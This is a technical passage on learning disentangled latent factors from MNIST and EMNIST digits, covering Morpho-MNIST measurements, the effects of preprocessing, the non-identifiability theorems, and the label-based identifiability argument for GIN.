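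Run C tested whether InfoGAN could discover more local features. Some of the training digits had a swelling at a random point on the stroke, and others had three small breaks of 1.5 pixels, placed away from the ends and crossings of strokes. InfoGAN had two binary codes that could represent whether each kind of damage was present. Castro and colleagues knew which digits they had altered, so they could check the codes directly, and neither binary code isolated either kind of damage. The overall MIG was 0.0507, so on average the most informative code's lead over the second was only about 5% of the attribute's entropy. The extra codes also seemed to make the ten-way code less clean.

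A convolutional network, a standard type of image classifier, learned from labelled examples to tell damaged digits from normal ones with 97.5% accuracy. So the information was in the pixels, and InfoGAN had codes available for it, but it learned to encode other variations instead. A researcher who looked only at the traversals of such a model could not tell that two factors were missing.

Castro and colleagues trained these models for 20 passes through the data without tuning any settings. They say their findings describe particular trained models and may not hold for other architectures, other datasets or even another run of the same set-up. This caution matters because the accuracy of JointVAE's digit variable varied so much between runs. InfoGAN can separate thickness from slant on data like this, since it did so in one run, but damage going unnoticed in one run doesn't mean it always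 will.

### How preprocessing changes height and thickness

A latent variable can follow a morphometric perfectly and still not match anything the writer did. Thickness depends partly on how each scan was rescaled, as the two 3s of different sizes showed, and the rescaling is not fully documented. Yadav and Bottou note that the original description of MNIST omits how the digits were cropped and which rules, if any, removed specks that did not belong to the digit. If a speck stayed in the crop, the crop would be larger, the digit would shrink more, and its strokes would come out thinner.

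The same handwriting has different measurements in MNIST and EMNIST. The taller of those two 3s has strokes 2 pixels wide in MNIST. After the conversion by Cohen and colleagues, it would be about 26 pixels tall with strokes about 2.6 pixels wide, not counting any effect of the blur. A thickness of 2.6 pixels therefore corresponds to different handwriting in the two datasets.

MNIST's 20-pixel box affects height more, because any digit that is taller than it is wide comes out about 20 pixels tall. Castro and colleagues therefore expected height to vary little. Only digits that were wider than tall come out shorter. For example, one that was 40 pixels wide and 30 tall becomes 20 wide and 15 tall. A low height in MNIST therefore mostly indicates a wide shape and gives almost no information about the size of the writing.

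This matters for variables that people have named after height. Sangari Abiz and colleagues found that variable 22 in their sparse VAE is active for every digit, and they read it as vertical contraction. Because of MNIST's scaling, a digit that is clearly less than 20 pixels tall should be about 20 pixels wide. So either the contracted digits also become wide, in which case "proportions" would be a better name, or the decoder draws digits that MNIST's processing could hardly have produced. Measuring width and height along the traversal would show which. EMNIST also scales each digit by its longer side, so the same question applies to the variable that Sorrenson and colleagues labelled height in GIN.

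Preprocessing can also remove a factor altogether. When Castro and colleagues applied their program to USPS, another set of handwritten digits, they left out slant because the digits had already been straightened to within about 1° of upright. The writers presumably slanted their digits as much as other people do, but a model trained on USPS could not learn this from the images.

### Variables that still need measuring

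A later VAE study on MNIST shows how much the measurements could add. In *Disentangling Variational Autoencoders*, Pastrana (2022) trained β-VAEs with ten latent variables, hoping to give designers separate controls over the look of a digit. With β = 10 and no labels, changing one variable turned an 8 into a 6 at one end of its range and a 3 at the other. Pastrana then gave the digit label to both the encoder and the decoder. Seven of the ten variables now had no visible effect, and the other three changed line weight, tilt and width consistently across the digits.

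That is a cleaner result than InfoGAN-A's, where thickness was spread over several codes. But Pastrana judged it by eye, and he moved each variable from −5 to 5. Six of ten evenly spaced values in that range lie beyond ±2, where few digits fall. The morphometrics could show how much each variable changes thickness, slant and width over the usual range, and whether the width variable also thickens strokes. Pastrana published his code, so this would not be hard. The blur that comes with a high β would complicate the thickness measurement, because it can move the half-intensity edge on which that measurement depends.

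Nobody seems to have published morphometrics for GIN or any other generative model trained on EMNIST. Sorrenson and colleagues named GIN's variables, including height and line thickness, by looking at traversals. *Analyzing Generative Models by Manifold Entropic Metrics* (2024), a later analysis of EMNIST models, shows each variable as an average map of the pixels it changes, so a person still has to name it. The Morpho-MNIST program would work on EMNIST digits, since it can measure any small grey image of a digit. It would cover the variables that change a whole digit but not some of the finer ones, such as GIN's "thickness of upper loop".

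### Digits with factors of known value

Measuring the original MNIST digits can't show which variables produced them. Researchers can instead add a variable themselves. If they rotate each digit by a known angle, the angle is a true generative factor, and they can compare a learned variable with it directly. Castro and colleagues did this with swellings and fractures.

Several later projects used the Morpho-MNIST software to set attributes to chosen values. *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (2020) introduces a version of MNIST in which thickness causes brightness, so thicker digits are also brighter. The researchers had models redraw a digit with its thickness increased by 2. Because they knew the rule, they could make the correct image and compare each model's version with it pixel by pixel. A model that had not learned how brightness depends on thickness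 drew thicker digits at the old brightness, while the model that included this dependence changed both. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) adds slant as a third attribute. A formula that depends on the digit sets most of the slants, and the rest come from real MNIST digits so that every class covers the full range.

The usual test for such models is to request an attribute value and measure it in the generated digit. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) does this for a hundred random values each of thickness, intensity and slant, and plots the measured values against the requested ones. *LeapFactual* (2025) reports the error as a share of the true value, so a thickness of 4.4 pixels instead of 4 has an error of 0.1. Relative error works badly for slant, which can be close to zero. Being off by 2° gives an error of 4 when the true slant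 is 0.5°, but 0.1 when it is 20°.

These models receive thickness or slant as an input, so the tests measure how closely the generated digits match the requested values. They don't show whether a model would learn the attribute without receiving it as an input. Using the same software to set and measure an attribute also risks circularity. If the software consistently overestimated the thickness of a 4, for example, the error would affect both steps and cancel out.

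Two studies from 2026 come closer to the recovery test by rotating digits through known angles. In *Constructing VAE Latent Spaces with Prescribed Topology*, van Hulst, Tomczak and colleagues (2026) rotated 500 handwritten 6s and 500 handwritten 7s by 180 random angles each, producing 180,000 images. They chose those digits because neither looks the same after a partial turn. Rotation is a problem for an ordinary VAE because its latent variables lie on straight lines, while an angle returns to its starting point after 360°. The nearly identical images at 1° and 359° may therefore end up far apart.

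Van Hulst and colleagues compared three models with three latent variables each. The ordinary VAE spread the angle over all three variables. The second model encoded the angle in one circular variable, though its zero point was arbitrary. The third added anchors, which are training penalties that tie images with known angles to chosen places on the circle, and its circular variable lined up with the true angle. They scored the models by comparing distances between latent points with distances between the true factors, where 0 is a perfect match. The ordinary VAE scored 0.625, the circular one 0.501 and the anchored one 0.325. The models ranked in the same order on digits shifted horizontally and vertically by known amounts.

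The scores improved, but the best one on rotated digits is still well above the 0.065 that an anchored model reached on simple artificial cylinder-shaped data. Both improvements also relied on prior knowledge. The researchers knew that the factor was circular, and the anchors also required the true angles of some images. Nobody has the true values for a writer's slant or pen pressure.

In *Learning Disentangled Representations with Quantum Variational Autoencoders*, Wang, Tan and Gerstein (2026) worked without anchors. Their model stores its latent information in qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, and they used two qubits for rotated digits. The data were 1,000 images of 3s and 7s, reduced to 8 by 8 pixels and rotated by random angles between 0° and 180°. Handwritten digits already lean, which would make the true angle uncertain, so before rotating the images they turned every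 3 to match one reference 3 and did the same for the 7s.

Then they trained small networks to predict the angle from one qubit at a time. Averaged over nine runs, the better qubit gave a much lower error than random states would, and the other was barely better than random. The gap between the two errors resembles MIG and has the same limitation. It shows that the angle is encoded mainly in one qubit, but that qubit might also encode the digit's class. Nine runs are better evidence than one, but rotations of up to 180° are a much larger and more regular change than the differences in slant between writers.

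## Why images alone do not determine the factors

Van Hulst and colleagues' model matched the true rotation angle best when they gave it the angles of some images. Without labels like these, a model could still learn variables that mix slant and thickness, even with unlimited digit images and perfect training.

### Two decoders that draw the same digits

Suppose that digits differ only in slant *s* and thickness *t*, and that these are independent standard normal variables. Each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and knowing one gives no information about the other. One unit of *s* might be 8° and one unit of *t* 0.6 pixels. Now define two new variables:

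*z*₁ = (*s* + *t*)/√2 and *z*₂ = (*s* − *t*)/√2

The new variables are also independent standard normal variables. Each has variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent. If we plot many digits as points with coordinates *s* and *t*, they form a round cloud. The new variables are the coordinates of the same points on axes turned by 45° (with one axis flipped), and the cloud is equally round on those axes.

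Decoder A takes two numbers, *s* and *t*, and draws a digit. Decoder B takes *z*₁ and *z*₂, computes *s* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2 and *t* = (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/√2, and then draws the digit as A does. If we feed independent standard normal numbers to both, the two decoders produce the same distribution of images, so we could not tell from any number of images which decoder made them.

Their traversals differ, though. Moving *s* changes only the slant, while moving *z*₁ from 0 to 2 with *z*₂ fixed at 0 raises slant and thickness by 2/√2 = 1.41 units each. The digit then leans 11° further and its strokes thicken by 0.85 pixels.

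A model with its latent variables rotated by any other angle fits the images as well as one rotated by 45°. At 5°, moving one variable by 2 units changes slant by 1.99 units and thickness by only 0.17, so most people would call that variable slant. Some of the equally good solutions therefore nearly match the interpretable factors, and their traversals look clean.

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, describe this as an old problem in statistics. It arises in factor analysis, which explains many measurements by a few hidden normal variables but cannot determine how those variables are rotated.

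### Independence is not enough

Rotated variables fit equally well partly because *s* and *t* follow a bell curve. Suppose instead that *s* and *t* are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. The points then fill a square, which becomes a diamond relative to axes turned by 45°. *z*₁ reaches its maximum of 1.41 only when *s* and *t* are both 1, where *z*₂ must be 0. The value of *z*₁ limits *z*₂, so the rotated variables are no longer independent.

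Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for hidden variables by trying to unmix the data into independent parts. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf, 2022) restates the classic result for linear decoders, where each pixel is a weighted sum of the latent variables. If the true variables are independent and at most one of them is normally distributed, ICA recovers them up to order and scale.

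A drawn digit is not a weighted sum of its factors, because slanting a stroke moves ink from some pixels to others. The uniqueness result for weighted sums does not hold for nonlinear decoders. *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1998) showed that if nothing restricts the decoder, infinitely many sets of independent factors always fit the same images.

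A construction that goes back to Georges Darmois in 1952 turns dependent measurements into independent ones. Suppose we measure the thickness and height of every digit, and thicker digits tend to be taller. We can give each digit two new numbers: the share of all digits that are thinner than it, and the share of equally thick digits that are shorter than it. A digit thicker than 70% of the others and taller than 40% of those with the same thickness gets 0.7 and 0.4. The second number is spread evenly between 0 and 1 at every thickness, so the two numbers are independent.

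We could instead have started with height and then ranked thickness among equally tall digits, which gives a different pair of independent numbers. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* concludes more generally that any function of the data can serve as the first independent variable. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) points out that different mixtures of two factors can be independent, so finding independent variables is not the same as finding the factors.

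### The impossibility theorem

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that for two or more independent factors *z* with a probability density, there are infinitely many invertible functions *f* that mix the factors completely without changing their distribution. Changing any one factor changes every output of *f*, yet *f*(*z*) has exactly the same distribution as *z*.

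The proof builds such a function in three steps. Suppose slant and thickness are both uniform between 0 and 1, and a digit has slant 0.84 and thickness 0.50.

1. Convert each factor to the standard normal value with the same rank. The digit becomes (1.0, 0), because 84% of a bell curve lies below 1.0 and half lies below 0.
2. Rotate, for example by the formulas for *z*₁ and *z*₂. The digit becomes (0.71, 0.71).
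3. Convert back to ranks. The digit becomes (0.76, 0.76).

The new pair is uniform and independent, like the old one, so using uniform variables avoids the rotation problem only when the decoder is linear. InfoGAN drew its two continuous codes from a uniform distribution, but its generator was a neural network that could undo all three steps.

Suppose some method finds perfectly disentangled variables for one decoder. A second decoder produces the same images from factors that mix those of the first, so the method's variables are entangled relative to the second set. The method uses only images, so its output is the same in both cases and must be wrong in one of them. More data would not help, a point that *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) makes by comparison with nearest-neighbour classifiers, which do reach the right answer given unlimited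 labelled examples. EMNIST's larger training set therefore cannot show which decoder produced the images.

The proof covers only independent factors. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent factors. This matters for handwriting because width and thickness may be correlated.

The theorem limits our ability to recover factors from images more than our ability to measure them. If we ran the Morpho-MNIST program on a traversal of *z*₁, we would see slant and thickness rise together and know that the variable was mixed. But this test relies on information that the images don't contain, namely Castro and colleagues' decision to measure slant and thickness.

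### Digit models whose meaningful directions lie off the axes

Mixed variables are easy to find in models of real digits. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space* (2020) shows that moving the latent variables of a GAN trained on MNIST in a random direction typically changes several properties of the digit at once.

Ardizzone, Lüth and colleagues (2019), in *Guided Image Generation with Conditional Invertible Neural Networks*, give a clearer case because we can read the tie off their training objective. They trained a normalizing flow on MNIST that also receives the digit label. Leaving aside a small penalty on the network's weights, training minimises the average over images of

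‖*z*‖²/2 − log |*J*|

Here *z* is the vector of 784 latent variables for an image, ‖*z*‖ is its length, and |*J*| measures how much the network stretches volume around that image. Rotating *z* changes neither ‖*z*‖ nor |*J*|, so every rotation of the 784 variables gets the same score.

The model did learn style. When Ardizzone and colleagues kept the latent variables *z* fixed and changed only the label, they got all ten digits in the same handwriting. They point out that the network could instead have learned ten unrelated codes, one per digit. They also found directions for width, thickness and slant, but none of these was a single latent variable.

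To find the directions, they encoded the test images and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which identifies the directions along which a set of points varies most. They then searched by hand among the first four components for directions with a clear meaning. If the encoded images followed the reference distribution exactly, PCA would single out no directions, because that distribution varies equally in all of them. But they had trained on images with a little added noise and encoded the test images without it. Presumably the encoded images then varied less along the directions that had carried only noise, so the directions that carried handwriting stood out.

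This method worked, and it is arguably better than hoping that the axes line up with interpretable factors. But people chose the three directions after looking at the images, as they did when naming the variables of InfoGAN and JointVAE. The digit labels didn't determine the directions either, because the latent variables have the same distribution for every digit. GIN lets that distribution depend on the label, which makes a recovery theorem possible.

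Factor analysis shows the same problem with much simpler mathematics. Gupta (2026), in *Analyzing the Structure of Handwritten Digits*, applied it to 5,000 MNIST images, 500 of each digit. The model is

*x* = *Lz* + noise

where *z* holds seven standard normal factors and each column of *L* is an image showing which pixels one factor brightens or darkens. Replacing *L* by a rotated version *LR* leaves the predicted pixel statistics unchanged, because *LR*(*LR*)ᵀ = *LL*ᵀ for any rotation *R*. With seven factors there are 21 independent angles to choose.

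Gupta chose his factors with varimax, a standard rule that picks the rotation in which each factor affects a few pixels strongly and the rest hardly at all. Before rotation the factors showed only broad trends, but afterwards he interpreted them as handwriting elements, including a central vertical bar, a ring, curvature in the lower half and an S-shape. He concludes that factor analysis breaks digits down into such elements, but writes that the factors are "not unique".

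The two statements are hard to reconcile. Varimax favours compact patterns, so it would probably produce some even if writers did not build digits from them. The paper describes its first factor as a vertical bar after rotation, but as loop structure when it plots the digits along the factors. The plot may use the unrotated factors, in which case "factor 1" refers to two different things. The study is small, and its sole author named the factors by eye, but the factors would be no more unique in a larger study.

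### Twelve thousand models

The theorem does not show how often real methods fail, because a network might favour the separated solution for reasons the theorem does not cover. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. They used six methods, all VAEs with an extra penalty, including the β-VAE. They tried six penalty strengths for each method and trained every combination from 50 random seeds. All the models had ten latent variables and the same network architecture.

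The researchers scored the models with six measures of disentanglement, including MIG. These measures require the true factors to be known, so the researchers did not use MNIST or EMNIST. Four of the datasets were variants of dSprites, and the others showed cars, toys and simple 3D shapes.

On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the other 41% came from the random seed. In many cases a lucky run with a bad setting beat an unlucky run with a good one. These figures apply to six related methods with settings the researchers fixed in advance, and the researchers say some methods might do better with other settings. Still, the result fits the variation Jeong and Song found between JointVAE runs on MNIST.

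The penalties mostly worked as intended, in that latent variables sampled from the encoder's distributions were nearly uncorrelated. But the means of those distributions, which people normally use as the representation, were often correlated, and for most methods a stronger penalty made them more correlated. As we would expect from the theorem, successfully enforcing a statistical property of the variables was not enough to separate the factors reliably.

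If some runs are good, one could train many and keep the best. The difficulty is recognising it. Locatello and colleagues checked whether quantities available without labels, such as the reconstruction error or the KL penalty, predicted the disentanglement scores, and found no clear pattern. They also tried choosing the settings on a dataset with known factors and using them elsewhere. They compared a model with the chosen settings against a randomly picked one and counted how often it did at least as well:

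| Where the chosen settings were used | Same score | Different score |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset, new seed | 80.7% | 62.6% |
| Different dataset | 59.3% | 54.9% |

A choice no better than chance would give about 50%, so very little carries over to a new dataset. Even the 80.7% result requires knowing the true factors of the dataset being studied. An extended version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, covered over 14,000 models and eight datasets and reached the same conclusion.

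Someone who trains several models on MNIST and picks the one with the neatest rows to name by eye is using their own judgment to supply information missing from the images. A researcher could do this more openly by training 50 models and keeping the one with the highest MIG for slant and thickness, as measured by the Morpho-MNIST program. That would probably give a useful model, but it would not be evidence that the model had discovered slant by itself.

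Locatello and colleagues also questioned whether disentangled variables are useful. They compared a simple predictor's performance with 100 and with 10,000 labelled examples, and found that higher disentanglement scores did not reliably reduce the number of examples it needed. They caution that the models were often poorly disentangled and that the study did not test other possible benefits, such as interpretability.

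### Built-in preferences

Locatello and colleagues conclude that disentanglement needs inductive biases, not that it is hopeless. Inductive biases are preferences built into a method that lead it to one solution among several that fit equally well, and they must suit the data. The 2020 commentary adds that the theorem does not account for any structure real data may have, and that some models may naturally learn the right factors.

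The VAE has such a preference because of the form of its encoder. Suppose an image determines slant to within 0.1 units and thickness to within 0.5. With *s* and *t* as its variables, the encoder can represent this uncertainty exactly, as two bell curves with standard deviations 0.1 and 0.5. In terms of *z*₁ and *z*₂, the same uncertainty is a tilted ellipse. A standard VAE encoder gives each variable its own standard deviation and cannot represent the tilt. Its best approximation lowers the training objective by about 0.96 nats per image when β = 1, so training favours *s* and *t*.

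If the image determined both factors equally well, the ellipse would be a circle and the preference would vanish. Buchholz and colleagues cite several studies showing that VAE training favours decoders whose latent variables change the image in perpendicular directions. Two changes are perpendicular if multiplying them pixel by pixel and adding up the products gives zero.

Some digit factors change the pixels in roughly perpendicular directions. Thickening an upright 1 adds ink along both edges of the stroke, while slanting it adds ink along one edge and removes it along the other, so the pixel-by-pixel products of the two changes roughly cancel when summed. Thickness and height are not perpendicular if thickening extends the stroke in every direction, as it did in Castro and colleagues' altered digits. Both changes then darken the pixels at the tips of the 1, and the sum is positive. A VAE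 that kept its variables perpendicular would have to separate thickness and height in some other way. Whether its variables matched the interpretable factors would depend on whether those factors happened to be perpendicular.

### A few labels

Labels deal with the problem more directly. In the two-variable example, slant equals 0.71*z*₁ + 0.71*z*₂, and two digits with exactly known slants are enough to find both coefficients. With ten latent variables and a linear mixture, ten digits would be enough. Real measurements are noisy and the mixing may be nonlinear, so it would take more, but far fewer than the 60,000 images in MNIST's training set.

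Weaker information might also work. Locatello and colleagues suggest using groups of images that share a factor, data ordered in time, and settings where a system can interact with its environment. The NIST forms may provide such groups. Yadav and Bottou traced each MNIST digit to a writer number, so one could give a model groups of digits written by the same person, which presumably have similar slants.

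Labels only help with factors that someone has already identified, though. Measured slants would give a model a good slant variable, but they would not separate pen pressure from pen width, because nobody recorded either one.

### Limits on the decoder

A third approach is to use only images but allow fewer kinds of decoder. Both decoders in the slant and thickness example were allowed, and a rule that excluded B would leave only the other. Buchholz and colleagues worked out how far several such rules determine the true factors when those factors are independent.

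| Decoder | What it must do | What the images determine |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Make each pixel a weighted sum of the latent variables | The factors, if at most one is normal |
| Conformal | Preserve angles, so that it looks like a scaled rotation close up | The factors, if at most one is normal (three or more factors) |
| Orthogonal | Make each variable change the image in a perpendicular direction | The factors locally; the full question is open |
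| Volume-preserving | Never stretch or squeeze volume | Not the factors, even locally |

"Locally" means roughly that no gradual change can turn the true solution into a false one, although a quite different false solution might exist. The conformal result is the strongest for curved decoders, but handwriting probably does not meet its condition. The ratio between the effects of width and slant would have to stay the same for every digit, and width changes a 0 much more than a 1.

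The negative result for volume-preserving decoders matters most for the EMNIST work, because that work uses GIN, which preserves volume. When the factors are normal, decoders A and B differ only by a rotation, and rotations preserve volume. So if A preserves volume, B does too, and the restriction excludes neither.

The same thing happens with other smooth distributions. The probability density over slant and thickness can be pictured as a hill, with points circulating along its contour lines like an incompressible fluid. No point changes height and no region changes area, so the distribution stays the same, but the points now have different slants and thicknesses. Applying this motion before the decoder gives a new volume-preserving decoder that produces the same distribution of images from mixed factors. Stopping the motion at different times gives a continuous range of false solutions,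 starting arbitrarily close to the true one. Any claim that GIN recovers the true factors therefore has to rest on its use of the digit labels.

### Two recent proposals, tried on MNIST

*Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (Nguyen and Fu, 2025) proposes a restriction that needs no labels and does not require the factors to be independent. It applies to the decoder's Jacobian *J*, a table with a row for each pixel and a column for each latent variable, where each entry is the rate at which that pixel changes as that variable changes. The method trains an autoencoder to reconstruct the images while making the volume log det(*J*ᵀ*J*) as large as possible and keeping the sum of the absolute values in each row within a fixed limit.

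Rotating the variables leaves the volume unchanged, so the preference for separated variables comes from the limit on the rows. Suppose some pixels respond only to slant, with row (1, 0), and others only to thickness, with row (0, 1). After the 45° rotation, the rows are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), and the absolute values in each add up to 1.41 instead of 1. To stay within a limit of 1, the rotated decoder must divide all its responses by 1.41, which cuts det(*J*ᵀ*J*) to a quarter of its value for the separated variables.

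Nguyen and Fu prove that each learned variable is then an invertible function of one true variable, if the true decoder's influences are diverse enough. Roughly, each factor must brighten at least one pixel, and darken at least one other, much more than any other factor does. They argue that this is more likely when there are many more pixels than factors. I would not assume that digits meet this condition, because neighbouring pixels mostly change together, and a pixel at the edge of a stroke changes with slant, thickness and width.

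On artificial data with five factors and 60 observed features, the method's variables matched the true ones with an average *R*² of 0.87 (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.47 for a plain autoencoder. However, the researchers had designed the data to approximately meet their condition. They also chose the strength of the penalties using separate data with known factors, which helped them with the step that Locatello and colleagues found difficult.

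Nguyen and Fu tested their method on MNIST with ten latent variables and images of 32 by 32 pixels. They encoded test digits and moved one variable at a time by up to four standard deviations in either direction. Raising one variable made 3s look more like 9s, and lowering another turned 0s towards 6s. For each of the four variables they show, ten different starting images changed towards the same new digit. They acknowledge that not all the variables had a clear meaning, and that some distorted the digits beyond anything a person would write. They suspect the cause is the network architecture and training procedure, which they had not adapted to images.

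The results, reported as preliminary, are discouraging for style factors. A variable that turns a 3 into a 9 mixes digit identity with shape, a problem for which Dupont criticized the β-VAE. Changing a variable by four standard deviations also takes it far outside the range of ordinary digits. The test can't show whether the theorem's condition failed, training failed, or both.

Lee and Gu (2025), in *Deep Discrete Encoders*, restrict the latent variables as well as the decoder. Every latent variable in their model is either 0 or 1. This rules out the 45° rotation, because the sum of two such variables divided by √2 can take values other than 0 and 1, such as 0.71 and 1.41. The latent variables are arranged in layers, with fewer in the deeper ones. Lee and Gu prove that the data determine the model, up to the order of the latent variables within each layer, if every latent variable has at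 least three "pure children", which are pixels or latent variables in the layer below that depend on that variable alone.

Lee and Gu trained a model, without digit labels, on 20,679 MNIST images of the digits 0 to 3, each reduced to 264 black-or-white pixels. The model has five on/off latent variables in one layer and two in the layer above. Each of the five lower variables makes some pixels more likely to contain ink and others less likely, so we can view its effect as a single fixed picture. Lee and Gu interpreted one picture as the shape of a 0, another as curves in two opposite corners, and the other three as different rotations. They interpreted the two upper variables as the amount of ink and as symmetry between top and bottom.

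A decision tree given only the switches identified the digit in 92.6% of test images, compared with 92.0% for a VAE. The VAE reconstructed the pixels somewhat better, at 82.7% compared with 79.9%. So a few switches keep most of the information about which of four digits an image shows, although the tree needed labels to map the switches to digits.

A fixed picture is easier to inspect than a traversal, which may look different from one starting digit to the next. The names still came from looking at the pictures, and "different rotations" covers three switches without distinguishing them. The uniqueness result also holds only if the model is correct. Slant varies smoothly from writer to writer, but the model can represent it only as a choice among a few tilts. Repeating the analysis with enough data might well produce the same five pictures, but they could be just the best summary seven switches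 can give of a process that has no switches.

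## The 22 variables that GIN found in EMNIST

Sorrenson and colleagues trained GIN on EMNIST digits and their labels. In the trained model, 22 of the 784 latent variables visibly changed the digits, and the researchers gave these names such as height and line thickness. They argue that these variables approximately match the ones that produced the handwriting. Their argument rests on a theorem about how labels restrict the possible variables.

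### What a second digit adds

The factors slant *s* and thickness *t* can be mixed to give another pair of variables, (*s* + *t*)/√2 and (*s* − *t*)/√2. If *s* and *t* are independent normal variables with a standard deviation of 1 among the 1s, then so are the mixed variables, and the 1s give no reason to prefer either pair.

Now suppose we add 7s whose slant varies twice as much, with a standard deviation of 2, while their thickness varies as before. Among the 7s, each mixed variable has variance (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5, and the covariance of the two is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, which is a correlation of 0.6. If a model's variables must be independent within each digit, this rules out the mixed pair but still allows *s* and *t*. Ruling out the mixed pair requires knowing which images are 1s and which are 7s, but not measuring slant.

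The argument works only if the spreads change in different proportions. If the 7s leaned further than the 1s on average but varied just as much, their points would form the same round cloud in a different place, and every rotated pair would still be independent.

### The theorem

A decoder can also mix factors in curved ways that no rotation describes. Khemakhem, Kingma and Hyvärinen (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, proved a result that covers these too. Their setting has *n* true factors and a conditioning variable *u*, here the digit label. Given the label, the factors are independent, and the distribution of each belongs to the exponential family, a large class that includes the normal, gamma and beta distributions. A density in this family has the form

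*p*(*z*|*u*) = *Q*(*z*)/*Z*(*u*) × exp(*T*₁(*z*)λ₁(*u*) + … + *T*ₖ(*z*)λₖ(*u*))

The sufficient statistics, the functions *T*₁ to *T*ₖ, are the same for every label. Only the weights λ and the constant *Z*, which makes the density integrate to 1, change with the label. A normal distribution has two sufficient statistics, *z* and *z*², with weights μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²).

Suppose that a model has latent variables *w* with distributions of this kind, and that it gives every image exactly the right probability for every label. The probability of an image depends on the density of its factors and on how much the decoder stretches volume around that image. Nobody knows how much the true decoder stretches volume. But the amount is the same for a 7 as for a 1, because the label affects the factors and not the decoder. Subtracting the logarithms for two labels therefore removes it:

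ln *p*(*z*|7) − ln *p*(*z*|1) = ln *p*(*w*|7) − ln *p*(*w*|1)

For example, suppose that slant, *z*, is the only factor, with a mean of 0 for both digits and a standard deviation of 1 among the 1s and 2 among the 7s. The left side is then 3*z*²/8 − ln 2. At a slant of 2 it equals 0.81, so an image with that slant is about 2.2 times as probable among the 7s as among the 1s. Any correct model must give the same figure when it is calculated from that model's own variables.

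Each side of the equation is a weighted sum of sufficient statistics plus a constant, and each further label adds another equation of this kind. With *n* factors and *k* statistics for each, there are *nk* unknown quantities on the left. Solving for them takes *nk* equations, and so *nk* + 1 labels, because one label serves as the reference. The solution is

*T*(*z*) = *A T*(*w*) + *c*

where *T*(*z*) and *T*(*w*) list the sufficient statistics of the true and the learned variables, *A* is a fixed table of numbers and *c* a fixed list. However curved the decoder is, only a linear mixture is left. The equations must be independent of one another, which is almost certain if the weights λ vary at random from label to label.

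### Comparing *z* with *z*²

A linear mixture of statistics could still mix slant with thickness. Sorrenson and colleagues show that for normal variables it cannot. Take one true factor *z* and two learned variables. The theorem gives two equations, one for each statistic:

*z* = *a*₁*w*₁ + *a*₂*w*₂ + *b*₁*w*₁² + *b*₂*w*₂² + *c*

*z*² = *d*₁*w*₁ + *d*₂*w*₂ + *e*₁*w*₁² + *e*₂*w*₂² + *f*

The square of the first line has to equal the second line for all values of *w*₁ and *w*₂.

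1. Squaring *b*₁*w*₁² gives a term in *w*₁⁴. The second line has no fourth powers, so *b*₁ must be 0, and so must *b*₂.
2. What remains of the first line is *a*₁*w*₁ + *a*₂*w*₂ + *c*. Its square contains 2*a*₁*a*₂*w*₁*w*₂. The second line has no such product either, so *a*₁ or *a*₂ must be 0.

That leaves *z* = *aw* + *b* for a single learned variable. Step 2 rules out the 45° mixture because no weighted sum of *w*₁, *w*₂ and their squares equals the product *w*₁*w*₂. Because the rows of *A* are independent of each other, the two coefficients cannot both be 0, and two true factors cannot correspond to the same learned variable. If only the means changed with the label, *z* would be the only statistic, with no second equation to compare it with, so the mixture would not be ruled out.

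Most of the other two-parameter distributions that Sorrenson and colleagues worked through give similar results. The relation is *z* = *aw* for the gamma distribution, and either *z* = *aw* or *z* = *a*/*w* for the inverse Gaussian, so a learned variable might be proportional to the reciprocal of the true one.

They also extended the theorem to cases where the number of true factors is unknown, as it is for handwriting. Khemakhem and colleagues assumed that this number is known and gave the model the same number of variables. In the extended version the model has more variables than there are factors, and the surplus variables have the same distribution for every label. Their terms cancel when one label's equation is subtracted from another's, so they carry no information about the factors. In principle, then, a perfectly trained model shows how many factors there are.

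The theorem therefore counts a variable as information if its distribution changes with the label and as noise if it doesn't. *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023) lists this reliance on the label as a limitation of all such results, since they assume that the label affects every factor. A person who filled in a NIST form presumably used the same pen for all ten digits. Pen width would then have about the same distribution among the 3s as among the 8s, and the theorem would count it as noise even though it changes the image.

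### A network that keeps volume constant

GIN is a chain of simple invertible steps called coupling layers. A coupling layer splits its input into two halves, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and passes the first half on unchanged. From the first half, small neural networks compute a scale *s* and a shift *t* for each number in the second half:

*y*₂ = *x*₂ × exp(*s*(*x*₁)) + *t*(*x*₁)

To run the layer backwards, the program recomputes *s* and *t* from the unchanged half, subtracts the shift and divides by the scale. The next layer changes the half that this one left alone.

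A coupling layer multiplies volume by the exponential of the sum of its scales. RealNVP, the earlier network that GIN modifies, allows any sum. GIN sets the last scale to minus the sum of the others, so the total is always 0 and the layer preserves volume. For example, if the first two of three scales are 0.5 and −0.2, the last is −0.3, and the layer multiplies the three values it scales by 1.65, 0.82 and 0.74, whose product is 1. GIN is more flexible than NICE, an older volume-preserving network that used only shifts.

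The model for EMNIST has eight blocks of convolutional layers, which apply the same small network at every position in the image, and two blocks that connect all 784 values. It has about 2.6 million adjustable parameters. Training minimises, for each image, the sum over all variables of

(*w* − μ(*u*))² / (2σ²(*u*)) + ln σ(*u*)

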